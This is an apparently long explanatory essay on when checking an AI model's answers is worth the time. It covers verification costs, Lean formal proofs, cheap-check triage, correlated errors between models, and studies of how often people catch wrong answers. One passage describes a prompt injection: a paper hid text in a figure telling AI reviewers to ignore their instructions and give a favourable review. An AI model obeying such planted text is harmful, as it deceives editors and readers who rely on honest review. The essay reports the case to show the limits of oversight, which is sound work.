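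Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers' duties to the court require so much checking that the net value of AI is often negligible. Whether this is true of a particular task depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Suppose a mistake in an hour's legal work would do harm equivalent to losing 6,000 minutes, and a careful check catches 95% of errors. If the check takes 50 minutes, the average total for using the model, including the harm from mistakes, is equivalent to 87.7 minutes, so the lawyer should do the work unaided. If the check takes 10 minutes, the total falls to 47.7 minutes, and using the model saves some time even at these stakes.

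*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the legal magazine Slaw, objects that the argument rests on no new data and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on parts of a file, not all of it. The calculation supports the second point, since one file can contain both kinds of task. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tests six kinds of financial paperwork and similarly concludes that a tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything, when checking takes much less work than producing, as it does for copying set fields out of a document.

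### How long to spend on a check

The office manager's check was a fixed ten minutes, but she could check for two minutes or thirty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best length by treating a check as a search. If there is an error, finding it takes 5 minutes on average, and each further minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. A ten-minute check finds about 86% of them. Lijo supposes that repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing one wastes 600, so each error found saves 590 minutes.

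At the start of the search, the user finds about a fifth of the errors per minute. The first minute is therefore worth spending only if a fifth of the error rate, multiplied by 590, is more than 1, which means an error rate above about 0.85%. If it is, the user should continue until the chance that an unnoticed error remains has fallen to 0.85%.

| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Answers with an error left in |
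|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the user saves eleven and a half minutes of checking per answer but lets through just as many errors. Until the model is good enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate. If checking became quicker, the user would save time and miss fewer errors. The share of missed errors stays exactly constant only if searches behave as Lijo supposes. With other search patterns, the share changes, but people who know the model has improved still have a reason to check less.

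Evans complains that a table with some wrong figures needs the same complete check at 91% accuracy as at 85%. He is right if he can't tolerate a single wrong figure. If a wrong figure does only limited harm, he should check less as the model improves and eventually stop.

### When the user cannot do the work

Suppose a landlord has deducted a tenant's whole deposit, and she asks a model how long she has to challenge this. She cannot work out the answer herself, and if she misses the deadline, she loses the deposit. Asking the model takes $2 worth of her time, and it gets this kind of question wrong 10% of the time. She could instead pay a lawyer $200, and lawyers get it wrong 3% of the time.

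If L is the size of the deposit in dollars, relying on the model costs her $2 + 0.1L on average, and relying on the lawyer costs $200 + 0.03L. The lawyer charges $198 more and reduces the chance of losing the deposit by seven percentage points, which is worth the money only if the deposit is more than about $2,830. For a $1,500 deposit, the model costs her $152 and the lawyer $245, while for a $5,000 deposit, the model costs $502 and the lawyer $350. If the model's error rate fell to 5%, it would cost her less on average than the lawyer for any deposit under $9,900.

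She could also spend half an hour reading the statute, which would take $15 worth of her time, and see the lawyer only if the statute seems to contradict the model's answer. Even if she notices only half of the model's errors, this is the cheapest choice for any deposit between about $515 and $8,050. So a person who could never have found the answer alone can still gain a lot from a check that is not very good.

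This comparison may understate the lawyer's value. A lawyer may notice that the tenant has asked the wrong question or has a better claim than the one she had in mind, and the tenant may be able to recover her loss if the lawyer was negligent. But the comparison shows that she can reasonably prefer a source that makes more than three times as many mistakes if it costs much less and little is at stake.

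### Errors in the estimates

At best, the tenant knows how often the model is right on some collection of questions, which may be easier than hers, so she does not know that it is right 90% of the time on her question.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives one reason why a model's average test score can mislead. He compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are the things it knows, and it has to guess in the gaps between them. If half the gaps are 2 metres wide and half are 8, the average gap is 5 metres. But the wide gaps make up 80% of the distance someone crosses, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A user who could accept gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge was safe. Gans's analysis is theoretical. A test whose questions were like the user's own would not have this bias.

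A model's average accuracy also doesn't show which answers need checking. Suppose the model gets 99.5% of one kind of question right and only 52% of another, and 80% of the office manager's questions are of the first kind. Its average is still 90%. If she cannot tell the two kinds apart, her best option is to check every answer, which takes 28.8 minutes per question. If she can, she should accept the answers to the easy questions and do the hard ones herself, which reduces her average to 16 minutes.

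Lawyers often lack evidence about where their tools tend to fail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who, without this evidence for the task in hand, has to verify everything or take a significant risk. Ahuja had models cite their sources and state a confidence for each item. A reviewer who started with the lowest-confidence items had to look at only 49% of the output, and in 17 of 20 set-ups this kept the remaining errors to 1% of items. Without stated confidence, the reviewer had to look at everything.

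Lijo shows that overestimating the model loses more time than underestimating it. In the example with the 5-minute search, a user who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on checking, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. A user who thinks the error rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. Users unsure of p should therefore lean towards checking.

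Lijo also tested the effect of a wrong estimate of the error rate, using an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. It was told that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste ten hours. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let an error through in 9 of the 40. Based on the times it was given, it saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

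Checking time is also hard to estimate, and Glyph expects people to guess too low. Glyph compares using a model to playing a slot machine, because people remember the wins and forget the small losses. A user who remembers the prompt that saved four hours may not have noticed the six hours of ten-minute attempts before it. People also tend to base their estimate on how long it would take to check a colleague's work, but a model's mistakes seldom come with clumsy wording, so the user has to go back to the sources. Lijo notes that in one METR study, programmers misjudged how much AI had sped up their work by about 40 percentage points. Timing a few checks would give a more reliable value for C than memory does.

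The loss from a mistake may be the hardest number to estimate, because a few very expensive mistakes can account for most of it. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use data on malpractice lawsuits to estimate what a wrong diagnosis costs. They put the average payout at $500,000, and their other figures imply that about one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, while the rest cost the doctor nothing. That averages $333 per error, although they round their estimate up to about $1,000. The estimate covers only payouts, so it is a poor measure of the patient's loss, which may be far greater and usually goes uncompensated.

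Personal experience is a poor guide to losses like these. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate GPT-5's failures, and about 3% were judged catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Suppose the same is true of the office manager's model, and that she loses an hour to an ordinary mistake and 300 hours to a catastrophic one. Her average loss is then about 598 minutes per mistake, almost all of it from the catastrophic 3%. If 10% of answers are wrong, about three in a thousand contain a catastrophic mistake, so she has a 55% chance of seeing none in 200 answers. She might then reasonably put L at 60 minutes and accept every answer unchecked, expecting each to take 8 minutes on average, when the true average is about 62.

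## Finding a check that costs less than the work

A check that misses half of a model's errors can still be worth making if it takes little enough effort. Some answers are quick to check, and others take longer to check than to produce. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives examples of both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished one by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. It takes seconds to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether it is good for people.

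Wei points out that preparation can make an answer easier to check. Marking a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and a programmer with good test cases can avoid reading the code line by line. Wei also argues that models are easier to train on tasks that are easier to check, because training works best with a fast and reliable signal of which attempts succeeded. If so, models will tend to be best at questions whose answers are easiest to check, and users will have to take more on trust where the models are weaker.

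These examples compare doing a task with checking it completely, but a partial check can take far less work. Suppose a model gives 4,042 as the answer to 47 × 86. Repeatedly adding the digits of each number until one is left turns 47 into 2 and 86 into 5. Their product is 10, which becomes 1. The digits of 4,042 also reduce to 1, so the answer passes. If the model had given 4,142, the digits would have reduced to 2, which proves the answer wrong. This check catches about eight in nine random errors, though it misses swapped digits, as in 4,402. For two 900-digit numbers, long multiplication takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications, while the check takes about 3,600 additions, so someone who could never have done the multiplication can still test the answer.

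### Whether checking is usually easier

John Wentworth thinks examples like sudoku are misleading because people mostly delegate tasks that are easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he thoroughly researched something in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, he would usually find a flaw he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He also gives a harder case, in which 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails. A worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was to blame.

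Readers objected that a buyer wants a refrigerator that improves their life, which it can do without being the best one possible. One said that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features rather than flaws. Part of the disagreement is about which claim the buyer is checking. A buyer can use a thermometer to find out within a day whether a refrigerator keeps food cold, but has no quick way to tell whether it was the best choice for them. People who use a model can often do what they need if they can check that its answer works, even if they can't tell whether it is the best one.

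Wentworth's title refers to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects that people will be able to delegate a lot of work to AI because checking is generally easier than doing. When the two argued about this on LessWrong, Wentworth gave the example that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a client doesn't need such a method, because a client who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for one where it is obvious.

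Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful work does not help against an opponent who looks for work that will fool the client. Christiano granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but said it is usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. One AI system could therefore search another's work for flaws, and a person would only have to judge the flaws it reported. Another participant objected that confirming individual flaws never establishes that none are left. Wentworth added that people would seldom notice when this kind of checking fails, so having seen few failures is little evidence that they are rare.

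Christiano's advice to send back what one cannot follow is useful to anyone with a model, since asking again takes almost no effort. But it works only if users realise that they have not followed the answer. An answer is more dangerous when the user has overlooked something and feels sure about it, which can happen even without an opponent trying to mislead them. If developers train a model to give answers that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.

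How hard an answer is to check depends partly on what comes with it. For example, multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but showing that a large number is the product of two primes is hard, because this means finding them. Even 8,633 takes some work. But if the person who chose the number also provides 89 and 97, the check is little more than one multiplication.

### Asking for the check along with the answer

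In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. Programmers already do this when they ask for a program and a set of tests. Cunningham suggests doing the same in other work, for example by checking a tax return against each of the tax authority's rules.

The tenant who wants to know when her landlord must return her deposit could ask the model for the section number and the exact sentence that sets the deadline. She might then find the sentence in five minutes instead of thirty. But this check, like others, is incomplete. The model could cite a real sentence from the wrong law, such as one about commercial leases. Finding it would confirm that the sentence exists, but she would still have to judge whether it applies to her.

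| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the answer | It worked this time | Harm that shows up later |
| Running tests | It is right in the cases tested | Cases that nobody tested |
| Opening the cited source | The source exists and supports the claim | Mistakes in the source |
| Checking a proof by computer | The formal statement is true | A formal statement that does not say what its author meant |

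Trying the answer worked well for the LessWrong participant who was setting up a recording studio, because they could see at once when the model had invented a menu. The participant also asked what bit rates to use for video and sound. A poor bit rate is harder to notice, because the camera will still record and the loss of quality may appear only in editing. Trying an answer is also a good check only when failure does little harm, so a patient should not test whether a dose is safe by taking it.

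The office manager who wanted a formula for splitting the electricity bill could check that the firms' shares add up to the total. But the shares would still add up if the formula divided the bill equally and the leases divided it by floor area. Comparing the results with last month's correct invoices would expose that mistake. Letting the model write all the tests would be risky, because if it misinterprets the leases, it may write both a wrong formula and a test that the formula passes. Cunningham similarly lists passing a specific test among the things that take little effort to verify, and meeting a full specification among those that take a lot.

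Opening the cited sources is probably the most useful check for factual questions. The economist John Quiggin used OpenAI's research tool to survey unfamiliar literature for a book on population, and he describes his routine in *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025). He gets the identifying code of every article and book, looks up each reference immediately, and compares the tool's summary with the article's abstract or a review of the book. Even with these checks, he found the tool much faster than searching on Google Scholar. He also pointed out that scholars copied one another's references without checking them long before language models existed.

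Quiggin is happy to quote an abstract without reading the paper, reasoning that if the authors have misdescribed their own findings, that is their problem. This is reasonable for a survey of what people have argued. Checking only the abstract is less useful to a patient who wants to know whether a drug works, because she needs the findings to be right.

Three months later, in *Adventures with Deep Research* (2025), Quiggin reported that he had nearly finished a piece on housework with the tool's help when he noticed that the references were incomplete. When he tried to fix this, every new draft seemed to lose more material, and he had to go back to a saved version. A reader of the post had once looked up six references that a language model supplied for an online debate, and counted five as fabricated. One of the five had the title of a real paper but the wrong authors, and another had a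 working code that led to a study of vitamin D. The user therefore has to check that a working code leads to the right paper.

Checking that a cited paper exists takes a minute or two, but many authors evidently skip it. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references* (2026), an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found that one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist. In 2023 the figure was one in 2,828.

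### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the most thorough check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

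About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. A formal proof spells out every step, including the many that an ordinary proof leaves to the reader, and the computer checks it down to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean does this with a small trusted program called the kernel (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lecture 14*). The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the proof can come from an untrusted source, and a reader does not need to know how often the model makes mistakes. If the sign error had made a step in a Lean proof invalid, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

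None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean. All three failed because of a single mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so it could easily have happened by chance. The way Lean's kernel works is a much better reason to trust Lean.

Until recently, formal proofs took far too much work for everyday use. Thomas Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic used AI to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

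A formal proof can still take extra work to write. A proof on paper can cite an earlier result, but if nobody has yet put that result into Lean, the formal version must include a proof of it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes an 18-page paper for which this was necessary. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

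Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that a reader still has to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem in the paper. Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. He uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Suppose someone writes in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but no proof of it, because the statement is false.

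A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be trivially true because it applied to no number. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed would think it proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Buzzard found a simpler mismatch in OpenAI's release. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture itself. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such differences quickly. But to read the statement of one recent formal theorem, the classification of finite simple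 groups, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully for all the groups involved. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the computer managed to prove it.

A tool called Comparator makes part of this easier. According to Lean's documentation, the user supplies a file with the theorem's statement, another with the proof, and a list of the axioms the proof may use. Comparator then confirms that the proof is of that statement and uses no other axioms. The reader can concentrate on the statement and ignore the proof, which may be millions of lines long.

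The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). Comparator did not protect against the bug. A second, independently written kernel called nanoda did not share it, but the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explain that one proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. An honest author is very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs with the same false proof, so Lean's manual, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends different precautions for honest attempts and for proofs that may be intended to deceive.

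Formal proof can also work for software. In a 2026 talk, Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input. Compression suits formal proof because correctness is easy to define, since unpacking a compressed file must give back the original. Wentworth objects that for most software, specifying exactly what one wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. Hardly anyone would know how to begin writing a formal specification for a question about a diet or a tenancy.

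### Saving the costly check for doubtful answers

When the only thorough check is expensive, a user can save it for the answers that most need it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method for this. A cheap check scores each answer from 0 to 1. The method accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to an expensive check, such as an expert's review.

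The two cut-off points depend on how much time mistakes waste. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, and so on for every score. Suppose also that a slow check takes 10 minutes and is never wrong, that accepting a wrong answer wastes 600 minutes, and that rejecting a right one wastes 60. For an answer with score w, accepting wastes (1 − w) × 600 minutes on average, and rejecting wastes w × 60. Accepting takes the least time when w is above about 0.983, and rejecting takes the least when w is below about 0.167. Anything in between should go to the slow check.

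Scores can be calibrated without being useful. If a model is right 90% of the time, a checker that gives every answer 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user choose which answers to check. The method saves work only if many of the scores are close to 0 or 1.

In practice the scores may not be calibrated at all, so the method adjusts the cut-offs as it goes. The user sets the share of wrong answers that the method may accept, say 15%. Whenever the more demanding check exposes a wrong answer, the upper cut-off moves up by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it, and down by 0.15 of a step otherwise. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the cut-off. A second rule adjusts the lower cut-off in the same way to limit the share of right answers that the method rejects.

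The method would fail if it never checked the answers it accepted, because it could keep accepting wrong ones unnoticed. It therefore also sends a small random sample of them to the costly check. If it samples one in ten, each mistake found counts ten times, to account for mistakes among the answers it didn't sample. Someone who uses a model every day could do something similar by thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen answers that look fine.

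Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

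With targets of 1%, the method solved nearly as many puzzles as constant checking and used 46% fewer resource-intensive checks. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the easily obtained scores were less decisive. There it reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8.

The method's guarantees hold only on average over all questions. Suppose three quarters of a model's wrong answers are about tax and a quarter are about medicine. If 5% of the wrong tax answers and 45% of the wrong medical answers pass the check, then 15% of all wrong answers pass. A user who asks only medical questions would be much worse off than the target suggests.

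### A second model's opinion

Asking another model is one of the easiest checks, since it takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the subject. Its usefulness depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, just as the usefulness of a second doctor's agreement depends on how that doctor reached it.

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so they agree on 82% of questions and 1.2% of the shared answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 6.4% of the time and both are right 86.4% of the time, so 6.9% of the shared answers are wrong.

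| Correlation between errors | Share of the first model's errors that the second exposes | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, agreement between them reduces the chance of error only from 10% to 6.9%. The check may still be worth a couple of minutes. If the office manager spends two more minutes asking a second model, and writes the formula herself whenever the two disagree, her average time for the invoices falls from 62 minutes to about 47. If the errors were independent, it would fall to about 21 minutes, less than the 28.8 she could achieve with her own ten-minute check.

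Real models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree only 33% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

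The 60% replaces the assumption that two wrong answers always match. It is separate from the correlation in the table, which concerns how often the models go wrong on the same questions. If only 60% of wrong pairs match, the chance that a shared answer is wrong falls from 6.9% to 4.3% at a correlation of 0.6, and from 1.2% to 0.7% if the errors are independent. Both studies date from 2025, so the figures for current models may differ, but a user has no good reason to assume that two leading models make independent errors.

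Sometimes models make the same mistake because of the text they are reviewing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, for any AI reviewer to ignore its other instructions and give a favourable review. Asking three models to assess that paper would not help much if all three followed the hidden instruction.

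Users can make a second opinion more independent by not showing the second model the first one's answer, which could influence it. The tenant could also paste in the text of the statute and ask what deadline it sets. The second answer would then be based on that text, while the first may have been based only on training data, so the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. If they disagree, she won't know which is right, but she will know that this answer needs a better check.

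## How often people catch a wrong answer

A source or a second opinion helps catch an error only if the person checking notices it. The office manager's best choice depended on whether she would catch 30% of errors or 80%, but both figures were made up. Researchers can measure the detection rate by showing people answers that contain known errors and counting how many they accept. In these studies, the share of errors people caught ranged from less than one in five to about four in five, and much of the difference comes from what people can see besides the answer.

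### Physicians and a model that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who assess skin conditions in their clinical work. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw a model's answer and the passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported the model's answer, the physician could keep or change the original choice. The invitation described the study as a test of a decision-support tool and did not mention that some of the tool's answers and citations were wrong.

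Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts also show what happened when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

| Model's advice | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Even before seeing the model's advice, the physicians were less accurate on the questions it got wrong, presumably because those questions were harder. In 48 of the 92 cases with wrong advice, the physician started with the right answer, and in 31 of those (65%) kept it. In the other 44, the physician started with a wrong answer, and no physician ended up with the right one.

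Physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). Chanda and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so the physicians could not have been deferring to a famous textbook. A passage could be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

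It was still reasonable for the physicians to consider the citations, because a citation that seems to support an answer is good evidence for it. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. However, the few wrong answers that come with a seemingly supportive citation are much harder to catch.

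It is uncertain how much harder a wrong answer is to catch when it is well cited. With only 23 cases, the true share of physicians who would keep a right answer against a well-cited wrong one could be from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have rated the passages more generously. All of them chose an answer before they saw the model's. Someone who reads the model's answer first has no earlier choice to defend and may catch fewer errors.

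### Three aids for judging an answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied what people could consult. They gave 162 adults in the United States answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. One article described a project in Scotland that left food out for predators so that they would eat fewer eggs and chicks of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The right answer for its main finding was that predators raided 22% of nests instead of 53%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35%, which sounds just as likely to someone who has not read the article.

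About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants had to mark each as correct or incorrect. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a model.

| What participants could consult | Seconds per answer | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
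|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught is too large for that. People who read the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. They therefore accepted nearly all of the right answers, which made up for most of the errors they missed.

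Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for a better model. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with the explanation would have missed more than half of the errors but still had the highest overall accuracy, at about 95%. Those with the full article would have judged 90% of answers correctly.

The effect of each aid also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three aids. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, they were less accurate with the explanation than with the full article. They were also somewhat less accurate with the three paragraphs than with the full article, though that difference could be due to chance. A list may draw on several parts of an article, and three paragraphs can leave one of them out.

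Participants had little sense of how well they were doing. Their average confidence in their own judgments was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Those who read the explanations missed the most errors but rated the model that produced the answers as more trustworthy than the other groups did.

Irons and colleagues asked the explaining model to justify each answer, whether or not it was right, and told participants that a different AI would check it. The result therefore concerns explanations written to defend an answer. A model asked to look for faults might have helped people more.

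In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates a model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working towards an answer.

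| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong ones almost as often as right ones. Adding an argument for the answer made them accept more of both. Seeing arguments both for and against it helped people catch errors the most, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

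People shown a model's reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, and those shown no explanation accepted 54.2%. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The advantage of seeing both sides, a gap of seven percentage points, could also easily be chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Asking a model for the best case against its answer is still worth trying, since it takes a few seconds.

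### Cheaper checks and more convincing answers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), distinguishes between additions to an answer that make it easier to check and those that only make it look more authoritative or complete. A link to the statute saves the tenant time, while a paragraph on why thirty days is a sensible period gives her more to read but nothing new to compare the answer with.

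The clearest evidence in the review comes from a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself, a flaw they could notice without checking anything else.

Citations saved the physicians a search and exposed some of the model's errors, but they also made other errors look well supported. For someone who never opens the links, citations can only make an answer seem more authoritative.

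General warnings seem to do little, because a notice that applies to every answer gives the reader no reason to check any particular one. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which medical students took a model's diagnostic advice just as readily whether or not they saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and in one study it helped them find errors in three kinds of task.

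The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because each can occur without the others. A person can doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or check it carefully and miss the mistake. Most of the studies in the review measured only whether people relied on the answer. When people accepted a wrong answer, it is therefore often unclear whether they checked it and missed the mistake or didn't check it at all. These problems need different remedies. A link to the source helps someone who would check if it were quicker, but does little for someone who cannot tell what the source proves.

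### Whether people check at all

Participants in most of these experiments had to judge every answer, but everyday users don't have to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what people do unprompted, using two large collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Of 368,644 user replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

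Nobody established which of the answers were wrong, so this figure is not a detection rate. It is also an incomplete measure of checking, because the records do not show whether a user clicked on a source or looked something up elsewhere. A user who read the statute and moved on without comment counts as having accepted the answer. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that received no reply, such as the last one in a conversation, which may be the one the user acted on. A model sorted the replies into categories. A person reviewed 200 replies it had labeled as requests to check and 200 it had labeled as disputes, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model missed.

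The questioning was unevenly spread. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers in the 10% of conversations with the most questioning. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. This may be partly because programmers learn of an error when their code fails to run, without having to look for it.

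Users often had little to check an answer against. About 32% of the answers contained phrases that appealed to research, reports or experts, such as "according to official guidance", but only 1.3% included a written web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the saved records may omit some links that users saw, and the method for detecting these phrases often flagged other text by mistake. Even so, such phrases usually came without an address for the source.

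People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. They most often said they always verify facts (68%), followed by numbers (52%) and work-related output (48%). These figures are not directly comparable with the 28.7%, because a person can double-check without telling the chatbot. People may also overstate how often they check, and Pyae did not observe anyone checking.

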